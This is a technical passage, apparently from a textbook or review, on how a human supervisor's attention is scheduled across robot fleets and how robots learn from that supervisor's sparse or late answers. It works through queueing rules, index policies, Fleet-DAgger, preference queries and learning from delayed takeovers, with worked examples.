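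Counting harm to other people can make the deadline earlier or later. If the operator leaves out the passers-by whom a waiting robot blocks, *k* is too low and the robot waits too long. Leaving out the workers whom a moving robot endangers makes *B* too low, so the robot acts too soon. The supervisor can weigh both harms when she answers, but at the deadline the robot uses only the numbers that the operator chose in advance, without input from the people at risk.

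A fixed requirement for confirmation in effect bans a robot from acting without an answer at the deadline. Electric Elves let its users set such bans. Some users forbade its agent, Friday, to move meetings to lunchtime, and others forbade it to decide alone in certain situations. The planning method applied these bans first, then maximized expected utility within them.

A robot that is only banned from acting without confirmation could stop somewhere dangerous while it waits, so the operator also has to ban stopping in dangerous places. The planning method that Scerri and colleagues used can handle both bans together. If every action in a situation is forbidden, the method also forbids the situation and any earlier action that might lead to it. A robot that may neither stop on a road nor enter a building site without confirmation would therefore not start crossing the road towards the site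 until it had its answer or knew of a safe place to wait on the other side. The method guarantees that the robot will have a permitted action, but only for outcomes that the designer included in the model. If a lorry parks in the safe place while the robot is crossing, and the model didn't include that possibility, the robot can still end up with no permitted action.

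## Which robot gets the supervisor first

Two requests are waiting when the supervisor of the delivery fleet becomes free. Robot 3 has driven into a courtyard and can't get out, so it needs her to take over for 3 minutes. Robot 2 sent its question about the cones a little later, and needs 1 minute. Robot 3 is in nobody's way, so each minute it waits loses one minute of robot time, but each minute Robot 2 waits counts as two because it also blocks the pavement and holds up passers-by.

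If she serves them in order of arrival, robot 3 is done after 3 minutes and robot 2 after 4. The total delay is 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11 minutes. If she serves robot 2 first, the total is 1 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 6 minutes.

In general, let *c* be what a minute of a robot's delay costs and *s* the minutes it takes to serve that robot. Serving robot *i* before robot *j* makes *j* wait *s*ᵢ minutes longer, which costs *c*ⱼ*s*ᵢ. The opposite order costs *c*ᵢ*s*ⱼ. Robot *i* should therefore go first if

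*c*ᵢ / *s*ᵢ > *c*ⱼ / *s*ⱼ.

The same comparison also works for longer queues, because swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order lowers the total cost and leaves every other robot's wait unchanged. The total is lowest when the supervisor always serves the robot with the highest cost per minute of delay divided by its service time. Schedulers call this Smith's rule, after a 1956 paper. If a minute of delay costs the same for every robot, the rule is to serve the shortest job first.

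The rule sometimes puts the more urgent robot second. Suppose robot 7 is blocking a shop entrance, with a delay penalty of 4 per minute, and needs a 5-minute takeover. Its ratio is 4/5, or 0.8. Another robot has a one-minute question and a delay penalty of 1 per minute, so its ratio is 1 and it should go first. The total penalty in that order is 25, compared with 26 in the opposite order.

Smith's rule needs an estimate of how long each request will take. In the queue calculation for the delivery fleet, the robots were alike and nobody knew in advance how long an answer would take, so a different order would not have changed the average response time. The rule can also keep robot 3 waiting in its courtyard for a long time if one-minute questions keep arriving, so a fleet operator would probably want to set a maximum wait.

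It also assumes that every minute of delay reduces the benefit of help by the same amount. Jiang and Wang (2019), in *Respect Your Emotion*, allow the benefit to fall at different rates for different robots. They fill the queue from the back, giving the last place to the robot whose benefit would fall least from waiting that long. If the wait would make help worth less than the robot's own judgement, their method rejects the request and the robot decides alone. They tested this only in a simulation with one person and ten robots.

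### A priority for each robot

Smith's rule ranks robots that are already waiting. But a supervisor with a free minute could also help a robot that is still working but likely to get stuck. Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) compute priorities for both cases in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*.

The main example is a fleet of delivery robots. Each robot has to pass a series of waypoints, and at each one it is either working normally or stuck. A working robot may reach the next waypoint, stay where it is or get stuck, and an operator's help changes the probability of each outcome. A stuck robot stays stuck until someone helps it. Every time step adds a penalty until the robot arrives, and the penalty is larger while the robot is stuck.

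A computer could in principle find the best choice for every combination of robot states. With seven waypoints, a robot has 15 possible states, counting arrival, so ten robots have 15¹⁰ combinations, or about 577 billion.

Dahiya and colleagues therefore treat the fleet as a "restless bandit" problem. The name comes from a gambler choosing which slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", to play. "Restless" means that the robots' states change even when nobody attends to them.

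The standard shortcut for such problems is the Whittle index, which is calculated separately for each robot. The calculation uses an imaginary charge for every minute of an operator's help. The robot should get help if the charge is low and go without if it is high, and the index is the charge at which the two choices are equally good. Each free operator then goes to the robot with the highest index, provided it is positive.

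For a simple case, take a stuck robot that costs *c* per minute until an operator frees it, which happens with probability *q* in each minute of help. Let *γ* be a discount factor, so that a cost one minute later counts *γ* times as much. If nobody ever helps, the total cost is *c* / (1 − *γ*). With constant help at a charge of *λ* per minute, it is (*c* + *λ*) / (1 − *γ* + *γq*). Setting the two equal gives

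*λ* = *c* × *q* × *γ* / (1 − *γ*).

With *γ* = 0.99, the index is 99*cq*. For Robot 7, *c* is 4 per minute and freeing it takes 5 minutes on average, so *q* is 0.2 and the index is 79. The robot with the one-minute question has an index of 99 and goes first. Smith's rule gives the same order because 1/*q* is the average service time. The full index also counts what may happen on the rest of the trip, and it assigns a priority to robots that haven't got stuck yet.

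The method works only if raising the charge never changes the best decision in any state from "don't help" to "help". Otherwise, a state may have no single break-even charge. Dahiya and colleagues derive conditions that guarantee this requirement is met. The conditions always hold if the operator can drive the robot to its next waypoint equally well whether or not it is stuck. If she can only clear the fault and leave the robot where it was, the conditions require that faults are not too frequent and that she is likely enough to clear them. For example, if a working robot has a 30% chance per step of moving on and a 30% chance of getting stuck, the operator needs at least a 14.6% chance per step of clearing the fault.

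In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, small enough to compute the best possible policy, the index rule's cost was at most 1.13 times that policy's. The index rule did worse as the number of robots per operator grew. In larger fleets of up to 25 robots, it had the lowest cost of the methods tested, and sending operators to randomly chosen stuck robots had the highest.

These results support the index rule for robots that fit the model. The simulated faults were drawn to satisfy the conditions, and the software was given all the probabilities. The model also assumes that an operator can switch robots at every step without losing time. A real supervisor has to work out the new robot's situation after each switch, so frequent changes in the ranking could take more time than they save.

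Computing each robot's priority separately also fails when helping one robot changes how long it takes to help another. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell, 2022) is about farm robots that get stuck between rows of crops, where the supervisor has to walk to them. Suppose repairs take no time, and one stuck robot is 4 minutes to her left while two others are 5 and 6 minutes to her right. If she goes to the nearest first, the robots wait 4, 13 and 14 minutes, 31 in total. If she starts on the right, they wait 5, 6 and 16 minutes, 27 in total. Ji and colleagues' method plans a whole route and revises it as the robots move. In their simulated farm, it reduced both task completion time and the supervisor's working time compared with simpler methods.

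Some recent systems rank by urgency alone. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to score driverless vehicles from 0 to 10 for remote operators. A score of 0 means the vehicle's planned path is safe and efficient, 5 means it is safe but inefficient, and 10 means there is an immediate safety problem. The model reads short messages about the road, nearby objects and the planned path, so it can flag a vehicle that hasn't requested help. It makes sense to help a vehicle in immediate danger before any other, however long that takes. Among vehicles that are merely inefficient, a ranking that ignores how long each one takes to help will often put them in the wrong order.

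### When help also teaches the fleet

A supervisor who steers a robot out of difficulty also produces an example that other robots could learn from. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) take this second benefit into account when assigning people to robots. All the robots run the same control program. When a person steers one of them, the system adds the person's actions to a shared dataset and retrains the program. "DAgger" is short for dataset aggregation, an earlier method that does this for a single robot.

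To compare ways of allocating people, Hoque and colleagues define the return on human effort as the expected value of

(*M* / *N*) × total reward / (1 + total human time),

where *M* is the number of people and *N* the number of robots. The reward adds up how well all robots did at every time step, and the human time adds up the steps that people spent helping. The 1 prevents division by zero. If 10 people spend 999 steps on 100 robots that earn a total reward of 50,000, the return is 0.1 × 50,000 / 1,000 = 5.

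Robots can earn a high return while doing their job badly. A fleet that earns half the reward with a tenth of the human time scores about five times as high, even if half the parcels never arrive. An operator with a minimum standard of service should look at the reward and the human time separately.

At each step, Fleet-DAgger gives every robot a priority and sends free people to the robots with the highest ones. A person stays with a robot for a minimum time, which prevents rapid switching. A robot with a priority of zero gets no help even if someone is free. The version that Hoque and colleagues propose normally ranks robots in this order:

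1. Robots that have failed and can't continue until a person resets them.
2. Robots that are uncertain what to do, because they are in situations for which the training data has few examples.
3. Robots that are likely to fail soon.

During an initial period, however, failed robots get a priority of zero and stand idle. The control program is still poor then, so a robot would probably fail again soon after a reset. People instead spend their time steering fewer robots, which improves the program for all the robots. Smith's rule would not produce this order, because it counts only the delay of the robots now waiting.

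Hoque and colleagues tested the method with 100 simulated robots, on tasks such as walking and turning a cube in a robotic hand. They also had two people remotely supervise four real robot arms that pushed blocks. The method's return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the methods they compared it to. This return is a ratio, so the result doesn't mean that the robots got 8.8 times as much done.

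Fleet-DAgger assumes that everyone who helps is equally good at it. More recent work drops this assumption. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 bidding system for shared assistance, by Costen and others, that weighs the immediate benefit of help against what it would reveal about the operator's ability. Fleet-DAgger also pairs each human action with the robot's situation at that moment, so learning from late corrections would require a different method.

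### Planning all the questions together

The methods so far are ways to choose which robot to help, but the number of requests also depends on what the robots do for themselves. Robot 2 could search the city's list of roadworks before asking the supervisor about the cones. If it finds the answer, she has a minute to help another robot.

Wang and colleagues include this choice in their model of software agents that share one person. Each agent has some work it can do straight away, but its task is missing one piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In every period, the agent can search its records for that information, do some of the work or wait. It can also submit a question and carry on searching or working. The person is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each. If the agent finds the information before it gets an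 answer, it withdraws its question. The aim is to minimize the total cost of delays, searches, notifications and answers.

A failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. If there is a 60% chance that they do, and a search finds the answer half the time when it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure, the next search has a 21% chance, and after two, 14%.

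In an example with these probabilities, the penalty is 1 for each period of delay, 1 for an answer and 0.1 for a search. The person is available half the time, and the agent has no other work. If the penalty for notifying her is at most 1.5, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while she is away, until five searches have failed. If that penalty is 8, the agent should ask only after three failed searches.

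An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than one without, because it can't work while it searches but can work while the person answers. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, adding one unit of other work changes the best first step from searching to asking, and the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. Being able to withdraw a question can have the same effect, because the agent can then ask without giving up the search. A designer who judges robots by how few questions they send would miss both benefits.

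#### Why the ranking depends on who else is waiting

Wang and colleagues also prove that no score computed separately for each task always picks the right question. Their example has three tasks with no other work left and a person who is always available:

- Task A costs 4 per period of delay, and a search has a 75% chance of finding its answer.
- Task B costs 1 per period, and a search has a 10% chance.
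- Task C costs 0.5 per period, and only the person can answer it.

A search costs 0.01, and notifying the person and getting her answer cost 0.05 each. Counting all later decisions, the expected totals are:

| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

With only tasks A and B, the supervisor should answer A first while B's agent searches. That search will probably fail, but B then waits just one more period, which does little harm. When task C is added, answering A first will probably leave both B and C waiting for her. It is then better to answer B first while A's agent searches, because that search will probably succeed and leave her free to answer C. A and B are the same in both cases, so no score based on each task alone can rank them correctly in both.

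Index rules can still be useful, because a rule that occasionally selects the wrong question can come close to the lowest cost. Dahiya and colleagues never claimed that theirs was always optimal. Smith's rule is optimal in Wang and colleagues' model when no search can succeed and no other work remains, because every answer takes one period.

#### Pricing the delay between pairs

An exact plan for many tasks takes too much computation, for the same reason as with the delivery robots. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy solves only small problems exactly:

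1. It calculates the lowest expected cost of each task with a person to itself.
2. It calculates the lowest expected cost of each pair of tasks that share a person. Subtracting the two separate costs gives the price of sharing for that pair.
3. It estimates the cost of any situation by adding up all the separate costs and all the pair prices. With ten tasks, that means ten separate costs and 45 prices.
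4. In each period, it chooses the searches, work and questions that minimize the immediate cost plus the estimated cost of the situation that follows.

If two tasks are both certain to need the person and neither has other work to do, sharing her adds a loss equal to the smaller of their two losses per period of delay, multiplied by the average number of periods until she is available. If the tasks lose 4 and 1 per period and she is available half the time, the added loss is 1 × 2 = 2.

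The estimate is exact when at most two tasks still lack information. In the example with A, B and C, at most two tasks lack information after one answer, so the policy correctly starts with B. Once no search can succeed, the policy's cost is at most twice the lowest possible.

Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks each. Its cost averaged 0.07% above the lowest possible and was at most 1.87% above it. On average, the policy cost 18% less than always asking about the most costly delay first, 29% less than searching once and then asking, and 31% less than asking in random order.

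Most of that saving remains without the pair prices. A version that used only the separate costs was on average 1.24% above the lowest possible cost, although it was 21% above it in the worst case. In a separate set of simulations, the pair prices mattered more with more tasks, saving 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. For a small fleet, it may be enough for each robot to properly weigh searching against asking.

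Wrong estimates can cancel out the benefit of the prices. When the policy underestimated the person's availability by 20 percentage points, the simpler version did better on average.

In a case study, software agents based on a language model chose suppliers for purchases, and a script stood in for the person. The agents made no mistakes in 640 purchases. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the policy cost 11.2% less than the simpler version. This is an average over only ten sets of tasks, and the saving varied widely between them, but it is close to the 9.4% that the model predicted.

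The case study can't show how the policy would handle errors, because the script always gave the right answer and the documents made it clear whether a search had succeeded. In the model, too, answers are always correct, and agents never act on a guess. But Robot 2 can guess, its supervisor is sometimes wrong, and some of her answers take much longer than others. Wang and colleagues list guessing as future work, so it isn't yet known how well the policy would suit robots.

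### Keeping requests out of the queue

Wang and colleagues rely on a central controller that knows the state of every task. Raeissi and Farinelli (2018), in *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, instead let each robot learn when to stay out of the queue. In queueing theory, seeing a queue and deciding not to join it is called balking. The classic rule is to join if the reward for being served at least equals the expected loss from waiting. Robot 2 follows this kind of rule if it asks only when at most one request is ahead of it.

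The classic rule is based only on the newcomer's own interests. It leaves out the delay for robots that arrive later and the consequences for a robot that tries to manage alone. Raeissi and Farinelli simulated boats that monitor water quality and sometimes need help from their operator. Boats that didn't join the queue for help failed 90% of the time if their battery was low, 40% if they entered a dangerous area, and 20% if they were about to lose their connection. Fixing a failure took the operator longer than handling the original request would have.

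Each boat learned by trial and error which requests to send. It received a reward for being served, minus the waiting and service time. It received a smaller reward for managing alone and a penalty for failing. In the most successful version, the boats could also see how long the queue was. Total idle time was up to 68% lower than with boats that always joined the queue and waited their turn.

The size of this reduction depends on the chosen failure rates and rewards, and Raeissi and Farinelli measured it only in simulation. The penalty for a failure also shrank as the queue grew, which favors riskier choices by the boats when the operator is busy. That may be acceptable for water sampling but not for a robot near construction workers.

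A robot can also prevent requests by leaving its surroundings in a better state for others. *Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026) simulates a restaurant with a robot cook, cleaner and server. Only the cleaner can wash dishes, so if it clears a table by putting a dirty bowl on the nearest counter, the cook later has to ask it for help. The planner generates several ways of doing the current task and scores each by its own cost plus the estimated cost of every robot's next task. As a result, the cleaner washes the bowl straight away.

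Planning that also considered the other robots lowered total cost by 20.5% compared with planning for the current task alone, and by 6.7% compared with planning only for the acting robot's own future tasks. The second reduction depended on the penalty for asking for help. Considering the other robots brought no benefit when there was no penalty, but when the penalty was 300 seconds instead of the usual 100, average task cost was 12% lower than with planning only for the robot's own future tasks.

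In the restaurant, help comes from another robot, not a human supervisor, but the same idea could reduce a supervisor's queue. A delivery robot that parks in a narrow passage may force the next one to ask her for a way round. Parking 10 metres further on would save her a minute. This should save the most time in a busy fleet, where each request also delays the robots queued behind it. Talukder and colleagues didn't test this because they gave each request a fixed penalty.

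### When software chooses the next robot

All these calculations assume that the supervisor can turn to whichever robot the software picks without losing efficiency. Lewis, Chien and colleagues, in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, tested this in two experiments, each with data from 30 people. Participants used several robots to search a simulated building for victims. The robots followed their routes on their own, but sometimes one failed and the participant had to steer it to the next waypoint.

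In the first experiment, participants supervised six robots in three 15-minute sessions. One session had no alarms, one listed all failed robots, and one showed a single alarm at a time, in order of arrival. All failures were equally hard to fix, so the order shouldn't have mattered. If people could follow directions without losing efficiency, the single alarms should have worked as well as the list.

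People found about the same number of victims in all three sessions, but the list helped them respond sooner. The total delay before they turned to failed robots was 933 seconds with the list, 1,120 with single alarms and 1,210 without alarms. Only the difference between the list and no alarms was statistically significant. With the list, people also selected robots that had a victim in view significantly faster than with single alarms.

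The second experiment had eight robots and four kinds of failure that took different times to fix. One display again listed all failures, one showed a single alarm in order of arrival, and one showed only the failure with the shortest expected repair. In theory, the last should have allowed people to fix the most robots. The averages per session were:

| Display | Failures fixed | Victims missed | False victim marks |
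|---|---|---|---|
| List of all failures | 17.8 | 15 | 1.1 |
| Shortest repair first | 17.0 | 13 | 1.2 |
| Order of arrival | 15.7 | 11 | 2.0 |

Showing the shortest repair first was somewhat better than showing failures in order of arrival, though the difference in failures fixed was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). It was no better than letting people choose from a list. But people with the list reported more frustration and missed more victims, perhaps because choosing robots took their attention away from the camera pictures.

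Lewis and colleagues suggest two explanations. Switching to a robot may be harder when someone else has chosen it, particularly if it is far from the last one. Or people may have ignored the software's choice because it conflicted with what they were trying to do. The single alarm also showed nothing about the other failed robots. The measure of situation awareness, how quickly people marked a victim after selecting a robot that could see it, was inconclusive, since people with the list were fastest in the second experiment but slowest in the first.

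The scheduling rule, shortest repair first, also optimized only part of the job. It is the best order for fixing many robots, but Lewis and colleagues had told participants that finding victims was their main task. A longer repair may have been worth doing first if the robot that needed it was about to enter an unexplored room, and a participant who saw the whole list could take this into account.

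Software could instead learn the order from the supervisor. Hoque and colleagues describe a study by Swamy and others that recorded how a person divided attention among four robots. The study then used a model of those choices to help the person supervise twelve. An order learned this way should conflict less with the supervisor's intentions, but it also repeats her mistakes. Ji and colleagues point out that the approach assumes her choices are close to the best ones.

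A simpler compromise is to list all requests in the recommended order and let the supervisor pick. If robots 2 and 6 are stopped at the same cones, she can answer them in a row and needs to understand the scene only once. A rule that assumes fixed service times would not account for this. Lewis and colleagues compared single alarms with an unranked list, so their experiments don't show whether a ranked list would combine the advantages of both.

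## Learning what a person wants from few and late answers

A robot that learns from an answer may not need to ask again. If robot 5 can work out from the supervisor's choice at the school gate how she weighs delay against keeping clear of children, it can make the next similar choice without asking her, and so can every other robot in the fleet.

### From one answer to a preference

A robot can learn from preference queries with the same model that it uses to calculate information gain, in which a person gives each feature of an option a weight. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, call the weighted sum the option's reward:

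*R*(A) = *w*₁ × *f*₁(A) + *w*₂ × *f*₂(A) + …

People don't always choose the option with the higher reward, so the model only makes that choice more likely:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*R*(A) − *R*(B))).

If option A and the alternative have equal rewards, the probability that the person chooses A is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's reward rises above the other's. After each answer, the robot multiplies the probability of each candidate preference by the chance that a person with that preference would have given that answer. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

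Robot 5 considers two candidates for what the person wants. Both give each minute of delay a weight of −0.25, so the longer route loses 1 point for its four extra minutes. The first candidate describes a person who puts speed first and doesn't mind the robot passing the school. The second describes a person who wants the robot to keep clear of children, so a route past the school loses 4 points.

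| | Speed first | Keep clear of children |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before asking | 60% | 40% |
| Reward of the shorter route | 0 | −4 |
| Reward of the longer route | −1 | −1 |
| Chance of choosing the longer route | 27% | 95% |
| Probability after she chooses the longer route | 30% | 70% |
| Probability after she chooses the shorter route | 96% | 4% |

Choosing the longer route is weaker evidence because, in this model, people who put speed first still choose it 27% of the time. If she chose it a second time, the probability of "speed first" would fall from 30% to 11%, but only if the two answers were independent. They may not be, because someone who misread the map the first time will probably misread it again.

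With more features, the number of possible sets of weights is endless, so Bıyık and colleagues represent the robot's belief by a sample of 1,000 sets. They had ten people answer 150 questions for each of two simulated tasks. In a driving task with four features, the car drove sensibly after about 70 answers, which would take nearly 12 minutes of one person's attention at 10 seconds each. One of the ten people preferred hitting another car to leaving the road, so a fleet operator still needs fixed limits on what robots may learn.

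### Questions that change what the robot does

Some of those questions may refine the weights without affecting the robot's behaviour. Robot 5 should take the longer route whether the penalty for passing the school is 4 points or 6, so it doesn't need to ask which is correct. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, therefore choose questions by how much worse the robot would do if it acted on one candidate set of weights when another was correct.

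The method takes the route that is best under one candidate, calculates its cost under the other, and divides that by the lowest possible cost under the other. Suppose the shorter route takes 10 minutes and the longer one 14. For someone who wants to keep clear of children, passing the school is as bad as 16 more minutes, so the shorter route counts as 26 minutes against 14 for the longer one, a ratio of 1.86. For someone who puts speed first, the longer route has a ratio of 14/10, or 1.4. The method adds the two ratios, multiplies the sum by the probabilities of both candidates, and asks about the pair of routes with the highest result.

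When two candidates have the same best route, both ratios are 1 and add up to 2. If both candidates are very likely, this useless pair could outscore a useful one. Subtracting 1 from each ratio prevents that. In their driving experiments, Wilde and colleagues used a version that is zero for identical behaviour.

They compared their regret method with one that chooses questions by information gain, using simulated users who answered ten questions in each of 200 runs. In one task, a mobile robot had to learn how much a user liked or disliked traffic in each of 18 areas. Both methods estimated these preferences poorly, but with the regret method the robot found the user's preferred path in nearly every run after five questions. With information gain, the average path was still about 15% worse than the preferred one after eight. In the four-feature driving task, the regret method's questions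 were also easier to answer because the two options differed more. Simulated users answered 94% of them correctly, compared with 84% for information gain.

What the mobile robot learned on one trip didn't predict how well it would do on another, because each weight applied to a particular area. A delivery robot would have the same problem if it learned about one particular school gate rather than schools in general. Wilde and colleagues also say the method still needs a study with real users.

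### Sending questions in batches

Once robot 5 has a supervisor's attention, it could ask her several questions. Researchers studied such batches for a different reason, because computers took too long to find each good question. In Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, choosing questions one at a time took 79 to 189 seconds per question, depending on the task. Choosing ten at once took about 4 to 6 seconds per question. Part of the speedup came from picking questions from a prepared pool, which the slower method did not do.

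A robot that sends its questions in a batch can't base any of them on the answers to the others. Suppose it must find, to the nearest minute, the longest detour the supervisor would accept to avoid a school, and the limit lies between 0 and 16 minutes. If it asks one question at a time, it can start with 8 minutes, continue with 4 or 12 depending on the answer, and finish after four questions. If it has to choose all the questions in advance, it needs fifteen, one for every minute from 1 to 15. It can also send two batches of three, asking first about 4, 8 and 12 minutes and then about the three values inside the remaining range.

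If the supervisor needs 40 seconds to get her bearings each time and 10 seconds per comparison, and each batch waits 2 minutes in the queue, as in the fleet of ten, the totals are:

| Plan | Questions | Supervisor's time | Time in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four single questions | 4 | 200 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Two batches of three | 6 | 140 seconds | 4 minutes |
| One batch of fifteen | 15 | 190 seconds | 2 minutes |

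The two small batches take the least of the supervisor's time, even though they contain more questions than necessary. The best batch size depends on how long she needs to reorient herself, which the studies of batches did not measure.

A batch also needs variety. The ten most informative questions may be nearly identical, and then nine of them are wasted. Bıyık and Sadigh's best method repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the less informative one until ten are left. The 2024 paper instead scores a whole batch. In the simplest form, the score of two questions is

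(*q*₁ × *q*₂)² × (1 − *S*²),

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are their information gains and *S* is their similarity, from 0 to 1. Two questions worth 0.9 bits each with a similarity of 0.95 score 0.06. Replacing one of them with a question worth only 0.6 bits but with a similarity of 0.2 raises the score to 0.28. With 100 simulated users per task, this method learned more from the same number of questions than the other batch methods in four of five tasks.

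In Bıyık and Sadigh's test on a simple artificial system, the robot learned more per question by asking one at a time than by any batch method. Asking one at a time did worse in two more complicated tasks, probably because the search for good questions got stuck. Bıyık and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later, since early answers are the most useful for choosing what to ask next. Several people with the same preferences can also split a batch.

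### Asking only when the answer affects the next action

Both approaches work best if the robot learns before it starts a job. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* is about robots that ask during the job. At each step, the robot considers a possible question and works out what it would believe after each possible answer. It then calculates how much an answer would improve its next action on average, and asks only if this improvement exceeds a threshold.

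At robot 5's fork, a perfectly reliable answer was worth 2.4 minutes. With the answer probabilities in the table, the robot would still lose 0.9 minutes on average after asking, so asking is worth only 1.5 minutes.

If robot 5 is already 90% sure that the supervisor wants to keep clear of children, her answer would still give it about 0.19 bits of information. But even if she chose the shorter route, there would be a 37% chance that she wanted to avoid the school. Wrongly taking the shorter route is three times as bad as wrongly taking the longer one, so the robot should take the longer route whatever she answers. Asking her wouldn't help at this fork, though her answer might help at a later one.

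In a study with 22 people and a simulated car, the car asked roughly 8 questions with this method and never repeated one. With a second method, which had the car ask whenever it was uncertain, it asked roughly 10, and more than 8 of those repeated the question from the previous step. The car's average speed differed from the person's preferred speed by 8% with the first method and 15% with the second. People also agreed more strongly that the car asked at the important moments when it used the first method.

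The calculation compares actions available now, so it works only if answers are immediate, as the method assumes. To give people more time, the authors propose predicting good questions several steps ahead. In a fleet of ten, where an answer takes 3 minutes on average, robot 5 would have to ask well before the fork. If answers arrive at a constant rate, asking 3 minutes ahead gives it a 63% chance of an answer in time. A 90% chance requires asking almost 7 minutes ahead, and the children may have gone home by the time the robot reaches the fork.

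### Which action was the person judging?

A late answer to a robot's question may be useless, but the robot can still match it to that question. If the supervisor presses a "bad" button without being asked, the robot has to infer which of its recent actions she meant.

Knox and Stone faced this problem with TAMER, a method they introduced in 2008 in which a person trains a software agent by rewarding and punishing its actions. For tasks with rapid actions, TAMER uses an assumed probability distribution for the person's delay to divide the feedback among recent actions. Suppose an agent acts every half-second and the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.25 to 1.25 seconds. Then the action from the last half-second gets 25% of the feedback, the one before it 50%, and the one before that 25%.

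This works when someone is watching one agent. If the supervisor of ten robots might take anywhere from 1 to 5 minutes to react, the same calculation divides the blame among 480 actions, giving each 0.2%. She could solve this by marking the bad moment in a recording, but that takes more of her time.

#### Learning from late takeovers

When a person takes over instead of pressing a button, the robot can also learn from what she does next, as in Fleet-DAgger. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) point out in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that the robot learns the wrong thing when the takeover comes late. If a person grabs the controls just before the robot hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid a tree at the last moment but may not learn to stay on its path.

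In one model, a person mentally adds up the robot's errors over a short window and takes over when the total exceeds a threshold. This threshold is low for an attentive person and high for a distracted one. If the robot makes an error of 0.2 at every step, a person with a threshold of 1 takes over at the sixth step, and one with a threshold of 3 takes over at the sixteenth. A single serious error can trigger an immediate takeover at either threshold.

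After each takeover, the person rates how late it was:

1. The robot had made a minor mistake.
2. It had made a serious mistake, for example one that would lead to a crash within ten steps.
3. It would have failed without immediate help.
4. It had already crashed, or the person could no longer prevent the failure.

Their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), turns these ratings into comparisons. It counts a stretch of driving that ended in a takeover as worse than one that didn't, provided the threshold for the first was at least as high as for the second. Otherwise the comparison would be unfair, because an attentive person may take over after a small error that a distracted one would let pass.

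LfDI learns a cost for every action from these comparisons, using the same kind of choice formula as for preference queries. It also adds random errors to the person's own actions and learns to give larger errors a higher cost. It then retrains the robot to imitate the person where she was in control and to avoid high-cost actions everywhere. The robot can therefore learn to avoid the early errors that led to a takeover, although nobody showed it what to do at those moments.

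Human experts supervised a simulated car on a busy motorway, at a roundabout and at a left turn across traffic. Zhu and colleagues compared LfDI with four alternatives. HG-DAgger only imitates the person's corrections. EIL also treats the steps just before a takeover as bad and earlier ones as good. A third method learned costs from people's answers to preference queries and, like LfDI, from random errors added to the expert's actions. People answered at least as many queries as there were takeovers. The fourth, called noisy expert, learned costs from the random errors alone. A run failed if the car left the road, drove on the wrong side or hit another vehicle.

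| Method | Motorway: distance | Motorway: failed | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: failed | Left turn: completed | Left turn: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| EIL | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% |
| Preference queries | 513 | 83% | 65% | 32% | 51% | 46% |
| Noisy expert | 381 | 84% | 56% | 40% | 50% | 45% |

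The gain was large on the motorway, where the experts had taken over more than 2,200 times, and small at the left turn. Part of the motorway gain came from extra unsupervised runs, in which every crash counted as a takeover that came too late. Without those runs, LfDI still did much better than the alternatives, covering a distance of 833 and failing half the time.

The experts' ratings also mattered. The experts were given a target threshold, which rose during training to imitate growing trust. When LfDI used this target instead of their own ratings, the distance fell to 706 and the failure rate rose to 58%. Rating thousands of takeovers is a lot of work, but people can do it afterwards, when no robot is waiting.

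These results don't isolate the effect of delay, because the experts weren't randomly assigned to intervene early or late. A separate test with a simulated walking robot and software in place of the expert did isolate it. The robot was trained with HG-DAgger on equal amounts of correction data, and it earned an average reward of 4,165 with low delay, 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay. LfDI's advantage in this task was small. With 150 takeovers and high delay, it earned 3,863, compared with 3,739 for preference queries, and the results varied by more than 300 points.

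For a fleet, the main weakness of LfDI is that its threshold is meant for a supervisor who sees every mistake but lets some pass. While she answers robot 2, she may not see robot 5. A serious mistake by robot 5 would then go uncorrected, and LfDI would rate that stretch of driving above one in which she corrected something minor. The method would need a record of which robot she was watching, so that it could exclude the driving she did not see.

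#### Learning from the moment of a takeover

Zhu and colleagues also assume that people wait longer before correcting a robot they trust. But *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by the same group in which people tended to intervene earlier, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. A designer therefore can't assume that a late takeover shows trust.

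The timing of a correction may still be informative if the person is watching. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections by 120 people. They assumed that the corrected movement was better than the one the robot had planned, and that the robot's behaviour had been getting worse before the person stepped in. In one version it got steadily worse, and in another it improved and then declined. Comparing the corrected and planned movements was particularly useful for inferring the person's goal, and the behaviour before the correction helped predict when people would intervene. The combination did well at both, even for people whose data the system had not seen. But if a supervisor looks back at a robot after a minute away, the timing of her correction mainly reflects when she looked back.

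### What a quick answer reveals

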